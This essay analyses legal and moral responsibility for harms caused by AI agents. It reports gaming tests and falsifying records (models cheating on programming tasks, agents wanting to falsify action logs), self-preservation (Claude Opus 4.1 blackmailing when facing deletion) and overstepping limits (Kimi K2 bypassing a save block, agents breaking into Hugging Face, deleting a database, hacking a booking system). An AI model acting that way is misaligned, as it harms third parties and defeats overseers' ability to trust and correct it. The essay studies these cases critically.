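Someone who apologises gives other people a claim on their future conduct. If they do the same thing again, the victim can remind them of the apology, and they have to explain themselves or lose some trust. This works only if the person who apologised is still there and remembers apologising.

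An instance of a model that makes a promise usually isn't around later to answer for it. When its session ends, the conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the next instance starts without any memory of it. That next instance did not make the promise and may never learn of it, so there is nobody to reproach for breaking it. In the two Grok notes, for example, the same product expressed regret to one user and contempt to another, and neither note restricted what it would generate next.

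Memory that lasts between sessions would help a little. The Rathbun agent, which posted its own apology after attacking Scott Shambaugh, could have written a rule against attacking reviewers into SOUL.md, and later sessions would have read it. But the operator or the agent could have deleted the rule, and agents don't always follow written rules, as PocketOS discovered.

A manager can ask a human subordinate "do you see why this matters?" and correct any misunderstanding in conversation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions. Ozer and Nti's results support this. Before the programming tasks, they gave seven models written dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in one of 700 cases.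 GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it, but then cheated in 86 per cent of the programming episodes. A promise from the same model would be the same sort of evidence as its answers to the dilemmas, although those answers were not quite promises.

The cheating stopped when the researchers added a sentence to the instructions stating that the specification took priority over the tests. With that sentence in place, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes. Developers also released new versions of some model families that cheated far less, but each new version was a separate system with nothing to apologise for. In both cases, people who could alter the system or its instructions made the change, and they are the ones who could usefully promise such changes.

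In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that the problem is deeper than memory. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, and to make them the agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself and a capacity to treat its actions as its own. In Keshet's view, language models have neither, because they calculate probabilities for the next piece of text and then sample from them. Sampling adds variation, but it doesn't involve anyone choosing or endorsing the result.

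A philosopher who defines understanding by how a system functions will reply that a description of sampling can't show what the system as a whole understands. That dispute is unlikely to end soon, but the argument from missing continuity doesn't depend on it. Even an instance that sincerely meant its apology could not act on it after its session ended. If developers build agents that keep their memories and dispositions for years, the argument from continuity will be much weaker, though Keshet's objection will remain.

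### Evidence without an account

Even if an AI system explains its actions poorly, investigators may still be able to find out why it acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how they can read the system's chain of thought, rerun parts of an episode, and edit the circumstances to see what changes. Investigators can't rerun events this way with a human defendant.

One of its cases concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The task was to add an automatic check to some code and save the change, but errors already in the code blocked the save. In 13 per cent of runs, the model went against its instructions and bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing them "would be a lot of work". The investigators treated these remarks as a lead and tested it. If the model was avoiding work, it would cheat less when there were fewer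 errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it would sometimes have advised others to leave the errors alone, but it never did. They also gave it a chance to hide the workaround from a reviewer, and it showed no special tendency to do so. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of anything worse.

Reruns can also correct a first impression. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in tests where it faced deletion, which looked like a drive to preserve itself. When the tests were rerun without an instruction to think about its situation and goals, the blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent.

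Rerunning a model shows what it tends to do, but not what caused its behaviour on a particular day. Investigators need a full transcript and a copy of the files as they were, and they may be unable to replay a run exactly if the agent used live websites. The model must also still be available. When Ozer and colleagues listed 46 versions to test, the service they were using had already withdrawn two.

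Investigators can also have difficulty getting access to the system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, after the Hugging Face breach, METR called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In its own investigation, METR got about 1,300 transcripts and interviewed nine researchers, but could not query the model that most of the agents ran on.

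The transcripts were still valuable because they contained the agents' raw reasoning. From it, the investigators learned that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but had joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. The agents were very interested in falsifying the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. That reasoning was useful as evidence about the agents partly because they had not written it for investigators.

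Unlike such evidence, an account is something that somebody gives to a forum and stands behind. A regulator deciding whether a product needs a new safeguard mostly needs evidence, and a system's explanation of itself is useful only as a lead to test. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, seems to take this view. Brinsa reports him saying in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. The PocketOS agent did break its written rules, so Ferguson's claim doesn't fit every case, but checking the audit trail is still the right way to find out whether a system followed its instructions.

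A court needs the same evidence to establish what happened. It also needs an account from someone who can explain why an agent could reach a token with full permissions, and who will still be there if the explanation turns out to be false. In the PocketOS case, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, came close to this by naming the fault, which outsiders could check, and describing a repair that customers can hold the company to. xAI could have done the same for Grok, but newspapers had to rely on a note that a stranger had asked the chatbot to write.

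## Proving legal fault: intention, knowledge and reasonable care

After establishing what an AI agent did, a court must still decide whether anyone was at fault. It can look for a mental element, such as an intention to cause the harm, or it can compare someone's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person, whatever they were thinking at the time. Most serious crimes require a mental element, but negligence, the usual ground for suing over an accident, requires only a lack of care.

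### Intention, knowledge and recklessness

Suppose a builder drops rubble from a roof and it hits someone in the street. The builder acted with intention if they meant to hit that person. They acted with knowledge if they only wanted to clear the roof but were practically certain that the rubble would hit somebody. They were reckless if they realised the rubble posed a serious and unjustified risk and dropped it anyway. A builder who never thought about the street had none of these states of mind but may well have been negligent.

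Legal systems differ over the details, but these are roughly the definitions in the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on. Knowledge can also concern facts. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes in the US require defendants to know the facts that made their conduct criminal, but not to know that it was illegal.

An agent that enters another firm's computers unprompted can appear to have the state of mind needed for legal fault. In the Hugging Face breach, METR found reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. A similar passage in an employee's diary would be strong evidence of knowledge. But nobody can prosecute the agent, because it is not a legal person, and no court has yet found a guilty mind in software. Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack,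 who is legally responsible?*, doubts that courts are ready to make such a finding.

There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in or was practically certain that it would happen. Recklessness is easier to argue, since staff had seen signs of unauthorised communication between agents weeks earlier. But recklessness means knowingly taking a risk, so someone who sees an alert and wrongly concludes that it is harmless is not reckless.

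### What the US hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. One of the Act's provisions on damage covers intruders who cause it recklessly, but the access itself must still be intentional.

Ryan Calo therefore thinks a criminal case over the breach would probably fail. He told eNCA that the company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway. Most lawyers would call that knowledge rather than recklessness, and the wording of the Act suggests that a prosecutor would have to prove at least knowledge.

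Victims can also sue under the Act, but they have to show that someone violated it, so they face the same problem of proving intention. They cannot sue under it for negligent software design. According to law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, no court has considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion. On 5 August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Act against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly accessed Amazon customers' accounts, but those agents were working for human users. Hugging Face has said it will not take legal action for now, so its own case is unlikely to settle the question soon.

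*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, October 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warns that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, "and yet no ...".

He starts by comparing AI agents with employees. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems in the course of the job, OpenAI would have been liable for the employee's wrong. An AI agent is not an employee and can't commit a legal wrong, so there is nothing for the company to be vicariously liable for. If nobody at the company had the required intention, the company hasn't violated the hacking law either. The victim can still sue for negligence, but the claim fails if the company took reasonable care. Every possible defendant could therefore have a defence, even if the harm was the same as a human hacker would have caused.

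Weil says only that this "could" be the case, and the conclusion doesn't hold for every break-in. A user who tells an agent to hack a bank has the intention a prosecutor needs to prove. Other cases fall in between. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes one from Australia, where a user asked an agent to book a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and removed another customer to make room. There is no suggestion that the user wanted the hack.

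### The innocent agent

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through somebody else. In an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a young child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder. Neither the nurse nor the child had a guilty mind, so the law treated them as innocent agents through whom the mother had acted.

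The doctrine works just as well if the innocent agent is a machine. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post about the breach, compares using a machine this way to ordering a dog to attack someone. The dog can't form the intent, but its owner can. The post adds that the owner must actually have had that intent. The doctrine connects a guilty mind with an act that someone or something else performed, so it doesn't apply if there was no guilty mind. It would therefore cover a person who sent a bot to rob a bank, but not OpenAI, which sent its agents to take a test.

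Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers the reverse case, in which AI agents hire people through online job platforms. A courier who delivers a package without knowing that it is part of a fraud is an innocent agent, and whoever hired the courier would normally be guilty. If an AI agent did the hiring, and its user had asked for something lawful, there may be no guilty person.

Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged Chail in this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and English law does not recognise such an intention in a chatbot. Chail could still be convicted,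 but there was no accessory to charge.

### Looking to the programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when two computer programs made a contract. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. B2C2's program had a fallback price for such conditions of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software then forced some customers' accounts to trade at that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

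Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 could not keep the benefit. This defence depended on what B2C2 knew about the mistake, but no human at B2C2 was involved in the trades when they took place. The majority instead considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew between writing it and the trades. They asked whether he had realised that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. He had not, so the defence failed.

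The majority in *Quoine* relied on the fact that the program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. It did only what its programmer had written it to do, so it was reasonable to ask what he knew. That reasoning is much less helpful for an AI agent. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to break into Hugging Face, and the agents' behaviour came from training that many people had contributed to. Engineers can make a language model deterministic without being any better able to predict what it will do. The programmer's knowledge mattered in *Quoine* because he had chosen the rule that produced the price.

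One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. His test was what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and such a trader would have known at once that something had gone wrong. This test does not require anyone to have known this at the time, which makes it easier to apply to an AI agent.

### A formal definition of intention

Intention could also be defined so that an AI system could have it, whether or not the system is conscious. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed under that other action. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would not bother if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

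In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y = Y_π in W)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, and π′ is another policy it could have followed. EU is expected utility, which measures how well the agent expects to achieve its goals. Y is a set of outcomes, and Y_π is how those outcomes turn out under π. On the right-hand side, the agent follows π′, but in the circumstances W the outcomes in Y turn out as they would have under π. The agent intends the outcomes in Y in those circumstances if the inequality holds and no smaller Y or W would satisfy it. The condition about smaller sets excludes side effects and strokes of luck.

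Suppose an agent sitting a test could steal the answers from another firm's server. Having the answers is worth 10 to it, and the effort of breaking in takes away 1, so stealing them gives it 9. An honest attempt without them gives it 3, so it steals them. If the agent were certain to get the answers anyway, an honest attempt would give it 10, which is at least as good as 9. It therefore intended to get the answers, and it also intended to gain access to the server, because access was the means of getting them.

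Suppose the break-in also crashes the firm's website. If the website were going to crash anyway, an honest attempt would still give the agent only 3, so it would still prefer to break in. By this definition, it did not intend the crash.

Legal intention is often broader than the definition Ward and colleagues use. They acknowledge that theirs captures what lawyers call direct intent and leaves out indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. They conclude that he did not intend to destroy the car. But if a person acts knowing that a result is substantially certain, American tort law treats them as if they had desired it. It would treat the destruction of Alice's car as intentional, and perhaps the website crash too, if the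 agent were a person who knew it would happen.

Nobody can simply look up an AI system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun seemed to be trying to get a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept going right, so it had not been trying to get the coin. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get the user an ambulance.

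The test can also give strange results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. It seems more likely that the extra sentence alerted the model to what it was translating. Investigators who used this test in court would have to rule out such explanations, as the investigators of Kimi K2 Thinking did when they suspected it of laziness.

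Even if a judge accepted that an AI agent had intended to gain access to a server, this would not identify a defendant, because someone would still have to decide whose intention it was in law. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a set of factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. This could allow a civil claim that depends on intention to go ahead, but it is harder to see how it could justify imprisoning someone for an intention they never had.

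### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Negligence avoids most of these difficulties because it does not require a guilty mind. The best-known statement of how much care is enough comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Hand wrote that a precaution is required when B < PL, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. L includes losses to strangers, which may be far larger than an AI company's own.

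A hypothetical firm tests how well its agents can hack. Stronger isolation from the internet would cost $250,000 a year. Without it, there is a 4 per cent chance each year that an agent will break into another company and do $10 million of damage. The expected annual loss is 4 per cent of $10 million, or $400,000, which is more than the isolation costs, so the firm is negligent if it doesn't pay for it.

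Real safeguards usually reduce a risk without removing it, so the relevant P is the reduction. If isolation lowers the chance from 4 to 1 per cent, it saves an expected $300,000 and is still worth buying. Also paying people to watch every test would cost $500,000 a year and save only an expected $100,000, even if it removed the remaining 1 per cent. The firm can decline to do this without being negligent, and if a break-in then happens, the victim bears the whole $10 million loss.

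Hawthorne addresses that remaining risk in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. He suggests that if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger that agents pose to third parties, companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. The usual alternative is strict liability, which would make the firm pay however careful it had been.

The formula's result is also only as reliable as the estimates put into it. In the example, isolation is worth buying if it lowers the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. One expert might put the reduction at 2 points and another at 3, and both would sound sensible, but a firm that went without isolation would be negligent only on the 3-point estimate. Insurers have decades of records on barges and cars, but there are no comparable records for AI agents.

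### What the firm could have foreseen

A court can't blame a firm for ignoring a risk that no reasonable firm would have noticed. American courts may ask about foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed the victim a duty, whether it was careless, and whether the harm was too remote from the carelessness. The last question is called proximate cause. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) explains that courts answer it by examining whether the specific harm was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct, and finds that AI makes these ideas especially hard to apply.

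Harm caused by AI agents can be hard to foresee, partly because people value agents for finding solutions that nobody had thought of. The exact route an agent takes into a stranger's computers will often be a surprise. But courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the outcome can depend heavily on how a judge describes the harm. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen every step its agents took to reach Hugging Face, but it could much more easily have foreseen that agents might hack something they shouldn't during a test of their hacking ability with some safeguards reduced.

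Firms will also find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen such incidents, which helps future victims more than past ones. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the live systems of three organisations during similar tests. Calo told eNCA that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

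A claimant may also find it harder to recover some kinds of loss. Negligence law protects people well against physical injury and property damage, but less well against purely financial loss, which is much of what a hacked company suffers. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.

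### Whose care a court should judge

In a car accident case, the court looks at how the driver drove, but in a case involving an AI agent, it could look at the developer's care in training and testing the model, the user's care in giving it a task, or the system's own conduct.

Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that the owner who runs an agent has the final responsibility, because the model only returns text and the agent software doesn't have to act on it. This fits the case of the person who ran the Rathbun agent, who chose to let it publish without review. It seems harsh on the fitness customer, who had no way to inspect the model and no obvious reason to expect a crime. The developer had a far better chance to find out whether its model would hack a booking system, and could make one change that protected everybody.

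If courts judged the system's own conduct, victims wouldn't have to find the mistake in a firm's training methods. Law professor Ryan Abbott proposed in 2018 that, when a computer takes over a person's job, courts should ask whether a reasonable person would have done what it did. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would clearly fail this test, since a competent engineer would have checked before deleting it. Since the agent can't pay damages, the company responsible would pay them.

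Human standards fit some of an agent's conduct badly, though. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* lists things agents can do that people cannot, such as erasing their own memory or letting other models see their internal activations. The question of how carefully a reasonable person would erase their own memory has no sensible answer. A human standard may also be too lenient where an agent could easily read every warning in a manual that no engineer would finish.

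The alternative is to compare the system with similar systems. This takes account of what the technology can do, but it lets the industry set its own standard. If every coding agent on the market sometimes deleted databases without checking, none of them would fall below the average. Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932, when tugboat owners pointed out that few tugs carried radios to receive storm warnings. He held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting safety equipment.

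Ramakrishnan suggests a partial solution based on the malfunction doctrine in product liability law, under which a product's failure can itself be evidence of a defect. Courts could apply a similar rule in negligence cases. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could go before a jury without further evidence of what the firm had done wrong. The firm could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

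### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) would base all of AI law on this sort of objective judgement. They think that AI programs, at least those of 2024, lack human-like intentions, so a company could escape liability that depends on intention by replacing an employee with a program. To prevent this, they propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would have courts ask whether the people who design, maintain and use the program took reasonable care. They also think that people already held to a higher standard than reasonable care, such as financial advisers with a duty of loyalty, should be held to that same standard when they use AI.

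Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why states of mind matter in law. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove something about what the speaker understood, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear that a court would misread them. AI programs have no liberty of this kind to protect, and they don't censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin therefore conclude that the usual reason for a subjective standard does not apply to AI programs. This reasoning would hold even if some agents turned out to have intentions.

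Defamation is one of Ayres and Balkin's two main examples. An American public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes, it makes little sense to ask what the chatbot knew. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a badly designed product and ask whether its makers chose training data carefully, tested it, filtered its output and warned users. In the matplotlib incident, the operator claimed not to have read the attack on Shambaugh before it went up. If the post had been defamatory, that claim would be a good defense against an accusation of knowing falsehood but a poor one against an accusation of carelessness, especially since the operator kept telling the agent, "you respond, dont ask me".

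A victim can still lose under an objective standard. Ayres and Balkin mention Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

The two remedies also conflict somewhat. If an agent breaks into a company and courts presume that it intended to, treating it like an employee would make its owner liable however careful the owner had been. If courts ask only whether the owner took reasonable care, a careful owner pays nothing, and the presumption about the agent's intention makes no difference. Ayres and Balkin seem to prefer reasonable care in most cases, which leaves victims with the risk that care can't remove.

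The proposal works best in civil law, where judges have developed many of the rules and the usual remedy is money. It helps prosecutors much less, because a court can't read "intentionally accesses" in the hacking law as "carelessly allows software to access" without creating an offence that Congress did not enact. The Supreme Court rejected a similar reading of a threats law in *Elonis v. United States* (2015), overturning a conviction that rested only on how a reasonable person would have understood the defendant's words. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* adds that due process generally forbids criminal punishment without some form of personal blameworthiness. Fraud and murder, like hacking, require more than carelessness.

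Legislators could create a new offence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether Britain, whose hacking law dates from 1990, should make it a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that could do real damage. A firm convicted of this would be guilty of releasing the system carelessly or recklessly, but not of the break-in itself.

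## Whether an AI system can deserve moral blame

A court can find a company negligent and make it pay without anyone resenting the company. Moral blame is more personal, because blaming someone means holding an action against them, which seems unfair unless they deserve it. If the person behind the Rathbun agent ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh, Shambaugh has good reason to resent that person. It is much less clear that he has any reason to resent the agent, even if it wrote the attack on its own.

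### Control, knowledge and moral reasons

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, as Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) note in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. People must be in control of what they do and aware of what they are doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning doesn't meet the first condition, and the nurse in the English case of 1840 didn't meet the second because she thought the laudanum was medicine.

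Many philosophers think that blame requires the ability to recognise moral reasons and respond to them, as well as control and knowledge. A four-year-old who hits his sister may control his arm and know that it will hurt her, but nobody blames him as they would an adult, because he doesn't yet fully grasp why hitting her is wrong.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that an action must come from a process, such as ordinary deliberation, that is the agent's own and is "moderately" responsive to reasons. The agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. A good enough reason must also be able to lead the agent to act differently in at least some circumstances. A shoplifter who would stop if a guard walked in meets this last requirement, but someone whose compulsion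 would make them carry on does not. The standard has to be fairly loose, because if it required people always to act on moral reasons, nobody who met it would ever do anything blameworthy.

Some AI agents appear to come close to deserving moral blame. The models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's programming tasks had usually noticed the problem. They stopped when told that the specification came first, so they could act differently. But they were obeying an instruction, which is not the same as responding to a moral reason. A better test would keep the instructions the same and change what was at stake, for example by mentioning that a hospital would rely on the code.

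Other evidence is less encouraging. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), whose work Keshet cites, found that most of the language models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. Rewording a question doesn't change the reasons for or against an action, so any test of responsiveness to reasons has to rule out this sensitivity to wording. Newer models may well do better.

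### Resentment and the people it fits

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson argued instead that holding people responsible largely consists in being prone to feelings such as resentment, gratitude and indignation towards them, as part of relationships in which each side expects some regard from the other. He called these feelings "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show one another. If a stranger treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes resentment appropriate.

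We suspend attitudes such as resentment in two kinds of case. If someone treads on your hand by accident, the accident excuses them, but they are still someone you could resent for other things. A very young child is exempt from most resentment. Adults think instead about how to teach or manage the child, an outlook Strawson called the objective attitude.

People's anger at AI systems doesn't show that the anger is fitting, since people also get angry at printers. Followers of Strawson usually ask whether the target could take part in the exchange that resentment begins. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) quotes the philosopher Coleen Macnamara's answer that the person blamed must be able to feel guilt and express it by making amends. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote a very good admission, but nothing suggests that it felt guilty.

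### A system that feels nothing

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature, which might give to charity or betray its friends, could be a moral agent. Véliz argues that it could not, and that algorithms can't be moral agents either.

1. An agent deserves blame only if it can act for moral reasons.
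2. An agent can act for moral reasons only if it values something.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. AI systems feel nothing.
5. Therefore, no AI system deserves blame.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it has never felt pain. Likewise, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping has never felt its arms ache, and the sight of a person struggling is only an instruction to it. Its "values" are items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

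Parts of the case are out of date. Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off in protest. People now change what AI agents do by arguing with them in plain English, and models often refuse tasks and cite ethical grounds. But a zombie, which behaves like a person without being conscious, could do the same, so this behavior doesn't refute the argument.

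The third premise is the hardest to accept. It is plausible for cruelty, since someone who had never suffered might not understand what is bad about causing suffering. It is less plausible for breaking a promise, which Gogoshin points out is wrong whether or not the other person ever learns the motive or feels resentment. Breaking into a stranger's computers is wrong partly because they belong to someone else, and it isn't obvious that one must have felt pain to see this.

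Véliz openly relies on David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without some feeling. Followers of Immanuel Kant would reject this premise because they think reason alone can lead someone to recognise a duty and act on it. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the eighteenth century and still do.

Véliz also discusses psychopaths, who can be intelligent and talk fluently about morality but feel no guilt. Some philosophers conclude that they are not full moral agents. This is good evidence that intelligence is not enough for blameworthiness, but psychopaths are sentient, meaning they can feel pleasure and pain, even if some tolerate pain unusually well. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary, because guilt and compassion depend on it, but not sufficient. That reply is consistent, but psychopaths most obviously lack concern for other people, and their case can't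 show whether a system without feelings could have such concern.

The fourth premise is about current systems. Véliz allows that a future AI might have its own desires and values if it were sentient, which might require a body. The argument therefore excludes systems without feelings, whatever they are made of, but could include an artificial system that has them. A court or a victim would find this criterion hard to apply, because a zombie would by definition answer every question exactly as a person would. They would need a theory of which physical systems have feelings, and there is no agreement on one.

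### Values that somebody else chose

Roboticists can answer an argument like Véliz's by promising to build the missing capacity into a future robot. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) avoid this reply by assuming a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and keeps those it finds best supported by reasons. They argue that even this robot might not be responsible. Their 2019 paper makes the stronger claim that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires.

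1. An agent deserves blame only if it is autonomous, meaning that it governs itself by values that are its own.
2. Values that others have engineered into an agent are not its own in this sense.
3. Engineers put values into AI systems.
4. Therefore, no AI system deserves blame, whatever its capacities.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as its present state of mind. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, because she cares about philosophy above all else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Mele concludes that only Ann's devotion is autonomous, even though the two women now have the same values.

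The obvious reply is that nobody chooses their upbringing. Parents and schools give children values before they can judge them, yet most children grow into adults who deserve blame for what they do. Hakli and Mäkelä tell a story that supports this reply. A soldier's son absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, rethinks his life and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether anyone can imagine a robot doing the same. But the robot in their main argument could, because they assume it can reflect on its values and change them. If reflection makes the son's new values his own, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also make the robot's new values its own.

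They could answer that the engineers also built the robot's ability to reflect, and so decided in advance which reasons it would find convincing. But genes and parents also shape a child's ability to reflect, though without such a precise plan, so the plan would have to make the difference. Mele later tested this with a case in which a goddess assembles a human embryo so that it will grow into a man who does one particular thing thirty years later. Some philosophers conclude that the man isn't responsible for it. Others point out that a man with the same genes and the same life, but no goddess, would deliberate in exactly the same way, and they would blame both men or neither.

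Beth's case also differs from that of a newly trained model, which has no earlier values for training to override. The brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had, along with her ability to decide whether to change them. Retraining a model that already had settled values would be a closer parallel.

The third premise is also weaker than it looks. Developers try to give models good values, but they don't fully control the result, and nobody at OpenAI chose whatever led its agents to break into Hugging Face. The argument from design is most convincing when a developer deliberately trains a system to do harm, but then the developer is the obvious person to blame anyway. When training goes wrong, no engineer has planned the behaviour, so the model lacks the feature that made it look like Beth, though the mistake doesn't make it autonomous.

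Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, unlike Véliz's, is meant to apply to any engineered system, however advanced. If it succeeded, no improvement in memory, reasoning or feeling could make such a system deserve blame. The comparison with upbringing casts doubt on the argument.

### Sampling and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet argues that responsibility requires commitments. In Keshet's view, commitments require states that mean something to the agent and an ability to take its actions as its own, and a system that samples one token (a word or part of a word) after another has neither. Keshet explains the first requirement by contrasting a person with a thermometer. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because the number means something to the people who read it and nothing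 to the thermometer. On this view, a language model's output likewise means something to its readers and nothing to the model.

Keshet is right that random sampling isn't choice, though few people would claim that it is. Keshet's argument depends on the claim that a system built to predict tokens can't have states that mean anything to it. It can't depend on sampling, because a model can simply take the most probable token every time, and this wouldn't make it any more of an agent.

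A description of a mechanism doesn't usually settle what the whole system can do, unless a further argument connects the two. A neuroscientist could in principle describe a person making a promise entirely in terms of cells that fire with certain probabilities, without using the word "promise", but the person would still have made one. Keshet takes the connecting argument from John Searle, who held that manipulating symbols by rules isn't understanding, and from Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could gain meanings of their own. These are serious arguments, but philosophers have disputed them for decades.

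Some critics define mental states by their function. Keshet replies that behaving like a thinking being does not establish that a system's states mean anything to it. This is fair, but the argument also needs a reason to think that the states definitely mean nothing to the system, and a lack of proof that they mean something is not such a reason.

Keshet's account of training is also out of date for many agents. It describes models that learn by predicting human text and only afterwards generate text themselves. Developers now commonly add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A coding agent trained this way has learned from whether its programs worked as well as from what people wrote. This makes Harnad's worry about a closed circle of symbols somewhat less pressing, although it doesn't show that the agent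 has commitments.

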